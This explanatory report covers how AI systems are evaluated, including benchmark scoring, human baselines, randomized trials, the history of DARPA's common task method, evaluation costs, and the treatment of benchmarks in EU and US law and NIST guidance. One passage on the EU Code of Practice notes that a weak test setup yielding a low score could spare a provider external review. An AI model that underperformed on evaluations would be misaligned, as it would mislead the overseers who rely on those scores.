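# Why automated AI benchmarks spread into policy and industry, and how evaluations involving people can be specified

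## Benchmarks, raters and participants: the basic ideas

An evaluation of an AI system is a systematic test of what the system can do, how it behaves, or how it affects the people who use it. The most common kind is the automated benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule that runs without human judgment at the time of testing. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes such tests as particularly useful when time, expertise or resources are short, but adds that they cannot meet every objective. In other evaluations, people judge the system's output, provide a standard of comparison, or use the system themselves.

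Suppose a county welfare office is considering a chat assistant that helps people fill in an application for food benefits. The form asks about income, rent, household members and medical costs, and a mistake can delay or reduce the payment. The office could ask the assistant a set of questions, have experienced caseworkers judge its replies, or let applicants use it and count how many hand in a correct form.

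### The parts of a benchmark

The office starts with the question set, which has 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one right answer. Examples include whether a cash gift from a relative counts as income and whether a retired applicant may deduct the cost of travel to a medical appointment. Both examples come from a real test set of 770 questions about California's food-benefit program. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, built that set by prompting GPT-4 with scenarios that drew partly on federal records of common errors, and two experts confirmed each answer.

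Besides the items, a benchmark has a test setup, which includes the wording of the prompt, the documents the assistant may look up, the time it may spend reasoning, and the version of the model. These choices can change a score considerably, so a score applies to a model together with its setup. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns that two providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities.

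A program scores each item here by comparing the letter the assistant chose with the letter in the answer key. An AI model often grades free-text answers, and the Network still counts the evaluation as automated because no person judges the individual answers. People do use their judgment earlier, when they prepare the answer key. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses "annotator" for whoever labels the test data beforehand and "evaluator" for whoever judges the system's output.

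Last comes the aggregate score, usually, as *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) notes, a single number. If the office runs each of n items k times and writes s = 1 for a right answer and s = 0 for a wrong one, the mean accuracy is

score = (1 / nk) × (sum of s over all items and trials).

Other rules for combining trials measure different things. A question that the assistant gets right in one of three trials adds a third of a point when the trials are averaged, nothing under a majority rule, and a full point under a rule that accepts any success. An applicant who asks once and acts on the reply should care about the average.

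### From evidence to judgment

Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, give a general form that fits this test and also fits tests with people in them:

E: X → Y

X is the evidence that the evaluator allows. Y is the set of possible judgments, such as scores, rankings, pass/fail verdicts or written diagnoses. E is the procedure that turns the evidence into a judgment. In the office's benchmark, X contains the assistant's final answer to each question, E consists of checking the answers against the key and averaging the results, and Y is the set of possible percentage scores.

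Once an applicant sits down with the assistant, X changes. The applicant asks something vague, the assistant asks back, the applicant misunderstands and enters take-home pay where the form wants pay before tax, and the assistant either catches the mistake or doesn't. The evidence is now a whole course of interaction, which Xuan and colleagues call a trajectory. One could write it as

(u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, …, f),

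where each u is something the applicant writes or does, each a is a reply from the assistant, and f is the finished form. Each u after the opening one can depend on the replies before it. A different reply at the second step would have led to a different question at the third, so nobody can write out the whole test in advance.

This dependence makes a test interactive in their sense, and even a long conversation can lack it. For example, NIST (2025) tested several chat applications in its ARIA pilot, partly with pre-defined prompts. The meal-planning script included "Actually, this is what I meant" and a puzzled question about missing cheese. These lines sound like a user's reactions, but NIST fixed them beforehand, so they stay the same whatever the application replies.

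An evaluator who collects a trajectory need not score all of it. If the office counts correct forms, it uses only f. That count can support a claim about completion, but not about whether applicants disclosed more than they needed to or nearly gave up halfway. Some questions do not require interaction. The office can find out whether the assistant knows the rule on medical deductions by asking it. Xuan and colleagues defend single-answer tests because they make systems easy to compare and anyone can repeat them. They want to add interactive tests for cases where the interaction is part of the ability under test.

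### Three roles for people

"Human evaluation" can mean at least three arrangements, which lead to different conclusions.

| Role | What people do in the benefits case | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Rater | Caseworkers read the assistant's replies and grade them | How good is the output, in these people's judgment? |
| Source of a human baseline | People answer the 200 questions without the assistant | How does the assistant's score compare with people's? |
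| Participant | Applicants fill in the form, some with the assistant and some without | What does access to the assistant do to applicants' results? |

Raters are useful where no answer key exists, such as in judging whether a reply is clear enough for a worried person who reads slowly. But a rater usually still sees only a single output. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, therefore class human studies of single responses as static, alongside ordinary benchmarks. They argue that such tests can measure what a model does but not its effect on a person's beliefs or behavior. For example, caseworkers might all call a reply clear, but applicants might still enter the wrong figure after reading it.

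A human baseline is a score from people against which an AI system's score can be compared. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes that people do the same tasks as the system under the same conditions, with the same instructions, response format and external tools, and that they be a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample suits a claim about general human ability, but the welfare office would probably learn more from testing its own caseworkers, since applicants now ask them.

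The condition about tools is easy to miss. In the study by Gosciak and colleagues, caseworkers without AI help answered 49% of the questions correctly, where guessing would have given 20 to 25%. A real chatbot for caseworkers, built by the company Nava, scored 85% on the study's questions. The researchers asked the caseworkers not to use Google or other aids, while the chatbot retrieves passages from vetted sources, as Chen, Esposito and colleagues describe in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*. The 49% is therefore on the low side as a human baseline, and caseworkers with the policy manual open might do much better.

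The same 49% can also be compared with the scores of participants who had a chatbot's help. Gosciak and colleagues randomly assigned 125 caseworkers to answer 45 questions either alone (31 people) or with a chatbot suggestion beside each question (94 people). This comparison avoids the difficulty above because both groups worked under the same ban on other aids. Caseworkers averaged 73% when 80 to 93% of the suggestions were right, a range that includes the real chatbot's 85%. That is far above 49% but well below what they would have scored by copying every suggestion. The office could not have got the 73% figure from either the chatbot's benchmark score or the human baseline.

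Although the trial had participants, it was not interactive in the sense of Xuan and colleagues. The researchers wrote the suggestions in advance, and caseworkers could not ask follow-up questions.

NIST's pilot shows how much a risk score can depend on how the test is arranged. It tested the same applications with pre-defined prompts, with people who tried to break them, and with people who used them in realistic settings, and it scored each on a ten-point scale where higher means riskier. The meal planner scored 6.3 on the pre-defined prompts and 2.8 with ordinary users, while an application meant to discuss television series without spoilers rose from 2.3 to 4.3. For the television application's sessions with ordinary users, the score was 5.0 based on the users' own answers and 3.6 based on the annotators' labels. This was a small pilot with seven annotators, and the scores combine somewhat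 different questions at each level, so the exact gaps mean little. Still, a buyer who saw only the results from the pre-defined prompts would have thought the meal planner was the riskier of the two, although it scored lower with ordinary users.

### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives much the same result. The assistant's replies vary from run to run. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, this happens even at the setting meant to remove randomness from its choice of words. This variation is a reason to run several trials per item. Raters raise a similar problem, because if two caseworkers grade the same reply differently, the grade depends on who read it.

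The score also depends on which questions happen to be chosen. If the 200 items are treated as a random draw from all the questions applicants might ask, an accuracy of 85% has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200), or about 2.5 percentage points. Another 200 questions of the same kind could easily have given 81% or 89%, and more trials on the same questions would not reduce this uncertainty. NIST has tried a more elaborate method, generalized linear mixed models, on results from 22 leading AI models. In many cases, this method quantified the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do.

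The score could be the same every week and still have little to do with whether applicants finish their forms. That would be a problem of construct validity, which is whether a measure captures what it is said to measure. The 200 questions can fairly be described as testing knowledge of the benefit rules, but not the ability to help people apply, which also requires noticing what an applicant has misunderstood. Counting correct forms comes closer to measuring that help, but it would not show if applicants took three hours to finish. The Network points out that automating the scoring can weaken construct validity, because it favors whatever a machine can score easily.

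Internal validity is the extent to which a study can show that one thing caused another. Suppose the office puts the assistant on its website and later finds that 60% of the applicants who used it handed in correct forms, compared with 50% of the rest. The assistant may have caused the difference, but the same figures could arise if the people who chose to use it were more at ease with computers, had simpler cases, and would have made fewer mistakes anyway.

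### Random assignment and power

A randomized controlled trial (RCT) addresses the second story by assigning the assistant at random. A coin toss decides whether each applicant who agrees to take part gets the assistant or the usual help (a printed guide and a telephone line). Because the toss is unrelated to age, schooling or the difficulty of a case, the two groups are alike on average in all of these, and in traits that nobody recorded. The difference between the groups' shares of correct forms then estimates the effect of access to the assistant.

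Many researchers call this effect uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) prefers "treatment effect", because "uplift" suggests an improvement, but the effect can be zero or negative. That caution is sensible, but "uplift" is fine if it covers positive, zero and negative effects and the report states what the assistant was compared with, because an assistant that beats a printed guide may not beat a patient caseworker.

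Randomization protects the comparison only while the groups stay as they were assigned. Applicants in the comparison group may use a public chatbot at home, which shrinks the difference between the conditions. The provider may update the model halfway through, so that early and late applicants use different versions of the assistant. And some people given the assistant will ignore it. If the office drops them from the analysis, it is again comparing people who chose to use the assistant with people who had no such choice. The main analysis should therefore keep everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to.

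Even a clean trial can be too small to detect a real effect. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If the assistant raises the share of correct forms from 50% to 60%, a trial with 30 applicants in each group would detect the improvement only about one time in eight, by the usual 5% standard of significance, because chance alone typically moves the difference by about 13 points in either direction. With 400 in each group, the trial would detect it about four times in five. In the small trial, a difference would have to reach roughly 25 points to be statistically significant, so whenever the trial did detect the improvement, the estimate would be more than double the true effect. The caseworker trial could detect an effect with 31 people in its smaller group partly because the effect was large and partly because each person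 answered 45 questions, whereas each applicant submits only one form, which is either right or wrong.

External validity is whether a result holds for other people, tasks, systems and settings. The office's trial would cover only one county's form, one version of the assistant, and applicants willing to join a study. Some direct evidence exists for the caseworkers. In their trial, a suggestion appeared beside every question, and participants said that only about half of the questions resembled their daily work. Chen and colleagues also report on a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organizations, where using the chatbot was optional. About 65% of those with access used it, averaging 14 prompts each over the whole pilot, and use declined over time. The account comes from the chatbot's developer, which had little reason to understate its use.

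## Why a fully specified test spreads

The welfare office could send its 200-question benchmark to an office in another state and get a score back the same evening. It could also send the plan for a trial with applicants, but the second office would have to recruit its own applicants and wait for them to finish their forms. Automated benchmarks have succeeded in large part because the whole test can be written down, and anyone who has the text can easily run it again.

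### What a complete specification allows

*AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (von Laszewski, Brewer and colleagues, 2025) divides a formal benchmark specification into dataset, task, metrics, constraints, computing infrastructure and results. The welfare office already has its questions, answer key and scoring rule. It would still have to write down the constraints, such as that the assistant may consult the county's policy manual but not the open web.

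Someone who has all this can repeat the test without asking its authors anything. That matters most to people with a reason to doubt the first result, such as a buyer who has only the vendor's word for the 85%. Rerunning a test is not always feasible, and von Laszewski and colleagues count heavy computing demands, scarce hardware and a lack of expertise among the main barriers. These barriers matter less for a multiple-choice test than for the large scientific benchmarks their working group deals with.

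Two developers who have never been in contact can also run the same questions under the same rule and compare their scores. Xuan and colleagues think that tests with fixed items became dominant because their results were easy to compare and read. It also helped that many tasks of the time, such as translation and question answering, consisted of one input and one output.

A percentage seems to need no training to read. A county commissioner who knows nothing about language models can see that 85 is more than 78. Moritz Hardt notes in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) that technology executives recite their company's MMLU score to shareholders. MMLU is a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, and presumably few shareholders have looked at any of them.

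The last advantage is that nobody has to judge individual answers. Suppose the assistant replies "probably not, but ask your caseworker" to a question whose right answer is no. Raters would have to decide whether that counts as correct, and they might decide differently if they knew whose product wrote it. A multiple-choice test fixes the correct answers before any system takes it. A developer with a low score can still dispute the answer key, but can't complain that a grader was unfair to its system in particular. Disagreements about what counts as correct move to the design stage, where far fewer people take part.

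### The common task method

Benchmarks began as a way to choose computers. *More than Marketing?* (2024) reports that public agencies buying computers relied heavily on standardized tests because they had to compare vendors fairly and thoroughly, while private firms could settle for cheaper, less rigorous comparisons.

Officials who paid for AI research had no comparable tool. The main American funder was the Defense Department's research agency, now called DARPA. For decades it gave a few universities large grants with hardly any conditions, according to *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history that draws on 45 interviews. Many program managers in the 1980s lacked the expertise to assess the work. According to a history that DARPA commissioned, they judged progress at grantees' meetings from "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness".

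Research on language had by then lost most of its support. In April 1964, a joint group of three federal agencies set up ALPAC, a committee on machine translation led by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories (Hutchins, 1996). In its 1966 report, the committee saw no near prospect of useful machine translation and, according to Hirst (2013), judged that the technology was not cost-effective compared with human translators. Three years later, Pierce also attacked speech recognition, comparing its appeal to funders to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. Koch and Peterson write that this criticism largely ended the funding of computational linguistics until 1986, apart from one program in the early 1970s.

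Anyone at DARPA who wanted to fund speech recognition again therefore needed a way to show that the money was producing results. DARPA used the common task method. It chose a task and gave competing teams the same recordings for developing their systems. It withheld other recordings until the evaluation so that no team could tune its system to them. A fixed metric determined the winner, who would get the grant, and every team had to share its methods.

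The usual metric in speech recognition is the word error rate,

WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of extra words, and N the number of words in the correct transcript. If a system hears "the patient is not allergic" and leaves out "not", it has made one error in five words, or 20%. Leaving out "the" costs exactly as much. People in the field knew that counting words was crude and ignored meaning. But a linguist and an engineer who disagreed about what it takes to understand speech could still agree on the count.

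Histories differ on whose idea this was. Koch and Peterson write that the program manager Allen Sears proposed it in 1985 and that Charles Wayne, who had just come from the National Security Agency, ran the first contest. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), which follows earlier accounts by Mark Liberman and Kenneth Church, mainly credits Wayne and Fred Jelinek of IBM.

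The first contest, in 1987, had two entries. Carnegie Mellon University entered a system that used hand-written rules about language. The company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that learns from recordings how probable words are, given the sounds. Theory-minded linguists had derided such models as "dumb engineering". BBN won narrowly. The next year, with five more teams invited, the statistical approach won decisively. Within two years, researchers had used a crude count to settle a question they had previously argued over without result.

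### From a funding tool to the norm

Researchers soon found the tests useful for improving their own systems, apart from any value to sponsors. With the data and scoring rule on their own machines, they could make a small change, measure its effect at once, and keep it if the score improved. Church calls this hill climbing and, according to *More than Marketing?*, considers it a key benefit of the method because progress no longer had to wait for an occasional official evaluation. Clear goals and ready-made data also made it easier for newcomers to enter the field. TIMIT, a collection of about five hours of speech first released on CD-ROM in December 1988, already had separate parts for training and testing.

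Machine learning researchers adopted this practice at about the same time. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes how the graduate student David Aha put a collection of datasets on a public server in the late 1980s, and how researchers came to rank algorithms by their results on the test portion of such data. In 1993 Bell Labs released MNIST, a set of handwritten digits reworked from NIST data. Conferences began to hold competitions without DARPA or NIST. According to Koch and Peterson, a paper eventually needed a record score to be accepted at the major machine learning venues, though such a score did not guarantee acceptance.

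Funders also kept pushing for metrics. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), a study based on interviews with language researchers, quotes one who dates a change in DARPA's funding to 2001, when Anthony Tether became its director. The researcher said the agency had previously paid for wild ideas that might lead to a breakthrough, but under Tether the attitude was "show me the metrics".

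The best-known success came in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet beat every rival by a wide margin in an annual contest on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. Its design was close to that of a network from 1989, but its makers had trained a far larger version, with 60 million parameters, on graphics processors. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning carried considerable stigma, and that it took striking results on a benchmark the community understood to change people's minds.

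As benchmarks spread, researchers often dropped one part of the original method, which was to keep the test set locked up. Statistical theory called for this, and DARPA had done it. Machine learning researchers put their test sets on the internet, where thousands of people tuned their models against them. Hardt points to later work that found this did less damage than expected, although by the textbook account it should have made the results worthless. Models that ranked high on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of things like frogs and trucks, also tended to rank high on ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset that resembles ImageNet in little besides size, and found that the main models ranked in the same order after being retrained on it. The accuracy figures did not carry over from one dataset to the next. So a reader of those older benchmarks could trust that model A was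 better than model B, but not that A was right 80% of the time on photographs in general. The order is less reliable for language models trained on much of the web, because nobody outside the companies that build them knows which models were trained on questions similar to those in the test.

### Numbers, trust and comparison

Theodore Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995), an older account of quantification, seems to fit this history. It argues that numbers and strict rules spread where trust is weak. Experts in secure positions rely on their own judgment, and they turn to rules when powerful outsiders demand a justification. In one of Porter's main cases, the US Army Corps of Engineers developed more uniform cost-benefit analysis because rival agencies, utilities and railroads kept challenging its projects.

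The speech contests fit this account well, because a distrusted field had to satisfy a funder that could not judge the work directly. The interviews in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* also fit. Senior researchers remembered a period of "patient money", when DARPA asked for no deliverables and everybody knew everybody at conferences. Some thought metrics took over when the field had grown too large to coordinate through personal acquaintance. Others gave a simpler reason, unrelated to trust: people arriving from statistics and machine learning brought their methods with them.

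Porter's account explains later developments less well. Researchers tested their systems over and over between official evaluations, and Bell Labs released MNIST, because quick feedback helped them build better systems, not because outsiders forced them to. The companies that now dominate the field have more money than any government program, and they too quote benchmark scores constantly. Customers and shareholders probably do need a number because they have no way to inspect a model, but weakness can't be the main explanation if strong institutions turn to numbers as well as weak ones.

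In *Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998), Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens use "commensuration" to mean comparing different qualities by turning them into amounts of one thing. This makes decisions easier, but it also makes it easy to forget what the common measure leaves out, as with the missing "not" in the medical transcript.

In AI, the common measure is often less stable than it looks. Hardt notes that when a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, adding weak models can change the order at the top. Suppose models A and B are ranked by their average place across three tasks. A comes first on two tasks and second on the third, so it leads with an average of 1.33 to B's 1.67. If two new models finish behind both A and B on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third, A drops to fourth on that task and its average becomes 2. B still averages 1.67 and now leads,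 although neither A nor B has changed. Espeland and Stevens's account fits this case better than Porter's, because the number depends on how someone chose to combine unlike things. Their account explains less about why a test like MNIST spread so fast. People could download MNIST and try it the same day, which was probably reason enough.

### What it costs to test five models

Low repetition costs may help explain why benchmarks spread, but a good benchmark can cost more to build than a trial costs to run. A February 2026 post from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, gives figures for both. Its author helped the research group Active Site run a $1.9 million randomized trial in which novices did laboratory biology with or without AI. The post puts the cost of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a benchmark on virology troubleshooting, at an estimated $0.4 million, and that of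 LAB-Bench, a benchmark on biology research skills, at $2.9 million.

The cost comparison changes when developers release five models and someone wants a result for each. The post gives no price for rerunning a benchmark, so this report assumes $10,000 per run for model fees and staff. Repeating a trial from scratch costs the full $1.9 million each time. That is surely too pessimistic, since the second trial could reuse the tasks and procedures of the first, so the table also includes a case where each repeat costs half as much.

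| Evaluation | Cost over five releases |
|---|---|
| Benchmark at VCT's price, usable throughout | $0.45 million |
| Benchmark at LAB-Bench's price, usable throughout | $2.95 million |
| Trial, each repeat at half the original cost | $5.7 million |
| Trial, each repeat at full cost | $9.5 million |

The trial could match the more expensive benchmark on cost only if each repeat cost less than about 14% of the original trial. It could never match the cheaper benchmark, which costs less over five releases than a single trial.

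According to METR, most of a trial's costs are fixed, and adding another model is straightforward once the participants are there, so one trial might cover all five models for little more than $1.9 million. But the original trial had only two groups, with 153 people split into about 76 in each. Splitting them into six groups, one for each model and one without AI, would leave about 25 in each, and chance variation in the difference between any two groups would grow by a factor of about 1.7. Keeping the original precision would take about three times as many people. All five models would also have to be available at the start, and four new frontier models came out while the original trial was running.

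Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. The trial took a team of four more than a year to set up and run, while companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The post therefore suggests running trials perhaps twice a year and using benchmarks for each model in between. It says the main shortage is skilled staff, especially people who can organize such a study.

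The post also answers the argument from cheap reruns. Much of the value of these biology benchmarks lay in showing that models did not yet beat experts. Once models do beat experts, the test can no longer rule out a danger, and most such benchmarks seem to reach that point within months. If each version lasts for only two releases, five releases need three versions. The total then rises to $1.25 million at VCT's price, which is still well below the cost of one full trial, and to $8.75 million at LAB-Bench's price, which is close to the cost of five.

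How much this matters depends on how often models are released. If four are released during the eight weeks that participants spend in a laboratory, then at that rate a benchmark that lasts six months will cover a dozen, so its cost per model stays low even though its cost per year has risen. The reply is strongest for someone who needs to assess risk throughout the year, however many models are released. Before any savings on repeat trials or new versions, two trials a year would cost $3.8 million, two new versions of the cheaper benchmark would cost $0.8 million, and two of the more expensive one would cost $5.8 million.

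New versions may also become more expensive. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, give a simple formula for how well a test item separates one leading model from another:

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z).

Here θ is the item's difficulty, c is the capability of the best models, and z, between 0 and 1, is how far the item has leaked into training data or become a target for tuning. The function φ is largest when θ equals c, because an item that every model gets right or every model gets wrong can't be used to compare them. As c rises, test makers need harder items, which only a few experts can write. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of an item rises faster and faster with difficulty. Their evidence is pay data from micro1, a company that supplies experts for AI training and evaluation work. On that platform, the pay premium over people's main jobs was about 28 percentage points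 higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. This supports the idea that the right people are scarce, but it does not measure what a test item costs or how quickly that cost rises.

The z in the formula also shows a conflict within complete specification. Publishing every item lets strangers rerun the test, but it shortens the time for which the test is worth rerunning. Esposito and Zhang's solution is to keep the live items secret and publish the procedures, including who wrote the items and how the makers check for leaks. DARPA withheld recordings for a similar reason. Outsiders then have to trust whoever holds the items, which a public test was supposed to make unnecessary.

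### The explanation from power

A rival explanation is that benchmarks spread because they suit those who already have money and influence. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) develops this explanation using the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's account of structural injustice, meaning harm that can arise from ordinary practices without anyone intending it. High scores bring citations, trust and customers, but achieving them takes computing power and data that mainly large companies have. Smaller groups must either chase the same scores or do work that few people notice, such as building systems for languages that the popular tests ignore. Branford and Kraft also use a comparison from *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024), in which researchers are like players who can play well, but within rules that others made.

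Branford and Kraft emphasize that benchmarks have kept their importance although their flaws are widely known. They conclude that measurement quality alone cannot explain the tests' authority. That seems right, but it does not make power a better explanation than specification. A test can be easy to copy, run and read while measuring the wrong thing, so the specification account also predicts that flawed tests will survive. Branford and Kraft describe this mechanism themselves when they write that important research which cannot "travel" as a score may struggle to gain traction. They accuse the powerful labs only of using and shaping the system, not of imposing it on everyone.

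The history partly supports both sides. DARPA chose the problems and provided the money at a time when researchers had few alternatives, and one researcher complained that formal evaluation was like being back in first grade. But many researchers had a low opinion of the early winners, hidden Markov models and later neural networks, and public tests gave the proponents of these methods a way to change that opinion. Once researchers saw that bigger networks scored higher, the same tests began to favor whoever could afford the biggest. Koch and Peterson compare more than $6 billion of US government spending on AI research in 2022 with at least $20 billion by Google, Microsoft and Meta.

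*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a related history of the same period, emphasizes the fit between benchmarks and deep learning. Benchmarks reward accuracy, and large networks excel at it. The networks are also opaque, so other scientists find it hard to judge them from descriptions of their design and rely mainly on the score. This would explain why benchmarking became more dominant after 2012, but not why it had already spread through speech recognition and machine learning.

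Full specification can also give more influence to funders with a stake in the results, because a test that anyone may copy for free earns its maker little. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a private producer captures only a fraction of the value that a good benchmark has for society, and so invests too little in it. Those who do pay for one will usually have another reason, such as an interest in the result. The model predicts that firms will try harder to influence a benchmark as more depends on its scores, and that they can do so just by affecting which items it includes. OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, shows why people worry about this. Branford and Kraft recount that OpenAI and the benchmark's maker, Epoch AI, kept the arrangement private until OpenAI announced a model with a record score on it.

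Most of the evidence so far fits both accounts, but researchers could take a few hundred benchmarks and record how completely each one is specified, what a run costs, who paid for it, and how many unconnected groups use it. If specification drives the spread, then among benchmarks from equally prominent sponsors, the cheaper and more completely specified ones should be used by more groups. If power does, a famous sponsor should matter more than whether outsiders can run the test. Rich sponsors can also afford better documentation, so the best evidence would come from cases where only one thing changed, such as a benchmark whose makers released the scoring code a year late. Researchers could also check what happens when the leading companies do badly on a well-specified test. If power drives the spread, the test should fall out of use, or its makers should come under pressure to change it.

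Xuan and colleagues find that academic benchmark work still centers on fixed questions with single answers, while the leading companies' own evaluation reports contain a more even mix of formats, including interactive tests. They attribute this to academics' preference for results that others can compare and reproduce. The finding fits poorly with a simple version of the power account, because academics, who have less money, keep to the traditional format more than the companies it supposedly serves. A defender of that account could answer that academics have little choice while reviewers expect record scores.

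*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) offers contrary evidence from the benchmarks that companies put in their announcements. For many of these, construct validity is played down and results are presented as progress toward artificial general intelligence. Many are described as broad measures of knowledge or reasoning but contain mostly science and mathematics questions. The study concludes that these benchmarks work less as standardized measurements than as "flexible narrative devices" for positioning a product. If so, market interest strongly influences which scores the public hears about. That is narrower than a claim about why benchmarks spread, because companies announce only some of the tests they run, and outside researchers can run others. Comparing the announced tests with the rest would show how far companies' preferences influence testing beyond their announcements.

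## Benchmarks in law, official guidance and government testing

Companies choose which scores to announce, but public bodies also influence which tests matter. A legislature can name benchmarks in a law, a regulator can accept them as a way to comply with a law, a standards agency can recommend how to run them, and a government can run its own tests. Officials have to justify their decisions to outsiders, so a test that is completely written down suits them. Even so, neither the European Union nor the United States has published a test with a pass mark that every advanced model must reach before release.

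### The European Union's AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's 2024 AI Act covers high-risk systems, including software that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for benefits. The welfare office's assistant probably wouldn't count as high-risk because it only helps people fill in a form, but a system that approved or rejected the form would.

The provider of such a system must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state both the level and the metric in the instructions for use. The article specifies no minimum figure or test. It requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, together with bodies such as metrology institutes. Until those exist, providers have a good deal of freedom in choosing the metric. This matters because a metric can hide errors. For example, if nine in ten applicants qualify for a benefit, a system that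 approves everybody is 90% accurate, even though it wrongly approves every applicant who doesn't qualify.

Article 51 determines which general-purpose models, such as those behind the main chatbots, carry "systemic risk" and therefore bring extra duties for their providers. A model belongs in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, as shown by "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The Act also presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A developer can work out this total from its hardware plans before the model exists. The Act sets no equivalent threshold for benchmark scores.

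The Commission can also place a model in the class by its own decision, using the seven criteria in Annex XIII. Six are the number of parameters, the training data, the computing power used in training, the kinds of input and output, the model's reach among businesses and its number of end users. The other is benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities. For this criterion, the annex mentions the number of tasks the model can do without more training, its ability to learn new ones, its autonomy and its access to tools, but does not specify which tests should measure these. The Commission may add benchmarks through later legislation, though its Joint Research Centre has published a critical review of AI benchmarks.

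### Benchmarks and uplift studies in the Code of Practice

Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them with standardized protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. Since July 2025, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has offered them a way to show that they comply, though they may choose another way instead of signing it. The Code's Safety and Security chapter lists benchmarks as an example of a suitable method, along with question-and-answer sets, red-teaming (in which testers try to make a system misbehave), simulations and human uplift studies. It does not rank these methods. Signatories choose methods that suit the model and the risk, and they must include some open-ended testing.

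The methods signatories choose have to satisfy the chapter's Appendix 3, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Few methods do well on all three. A benchmark of questions about dangerous biology is easy to reproduce but weak on external validity, while a laboratory trial with novices is closer to real use but hard to reproduce. A signatory that used only one of these methods would probably struggle to defend its evidence on at least one of the three requirements.

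The Code gives automated tests a more specific role in two passages. During development, signatories run lighter evaluations at points set in advance. These may be automated and need not meet the standards of Appendix 3. A signatory may also treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already assessed if, among other conditions, the new model scores no higher on relevant light-weight benchmarks. The signatory can then do without the independent external evaluators that the Code otherwise calls for.

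That comparison is the nearest thing to a pass mark in the European rules, but a low score helps the provider. A poor test setup usually hurts a company's reputation, but here it could spare the company an outside review. The Code requires signatories to draw out a model's full abilities when they evaluate it, so an outsider checking such a claim should look at the test setup first.

### State laws that require disclosure

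California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets developers choose how to assess their models, whether by benchmarks, trials, expert judgment or a mixture. Its main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of those assessments, the results, and the extent of third-party involvement. Each company must follow its own framework, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties if it doesn't. A company that commits in its framework to running a certain benchmark before each release is therefore bound to run it, but other companies are not.

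New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It also applies to developers with revenue above $500 million and requires them to publish a safety framework, but it prescribes no test. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further by requiring developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them, which amounts to a legal duty to specify an evaluation. Amendments agreed with the governor then replaced most of the bill's text with provisions modeled on California's.

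SB 53 also requires companies to describe how they take account of national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. This gives voluntary guidance some legal effect. A developer may ignore NIST's recommendations, but it must then explain publicly what it does instead.

### NIST's draft on automated benchmarks

The most detailed American guidance is NIST AI 800-2, a draft that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released in January 2026. It is written for technical staff at organizations that test AI systems. NIST sorts the practices into three groups: defining the objective and selecting benchmarks, implementing and running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results. A team that followed them would write down what it wants to learn before picking a test, record the settings, look for bugs, report its uncertainty, and limit its claims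 to what the test can support.

NIST started with automated benchmarks because they are already in common use and practical for organizations with limited means. According to Executive Gov, a news site on federal contracting, the draft describes benchmarks as well suited to structured, stable tasks with answers that can be checked, and less suited to subjective tasks or tasks with a person in the loop. The draft would help the welfare office with the 200 questions but not with the trial on applicants.

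The comment period closed on March 31. No final version seems to have appeared by early December, and the Network's July 2026 guidance still cites the draft.

Researchers at Princeton University objected that the draft concentrates on accuracy. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), they argue that reliability should be an objective in its own right, and they divide it into four parts:

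- consistency, or whether a system does the same thing when it repeats a task;
- robustness, or whether it copes with reworded instructions and technical faults;
- predictability, or whether it can tell when it is likely to fail;
- safety, or how bad its failures are.

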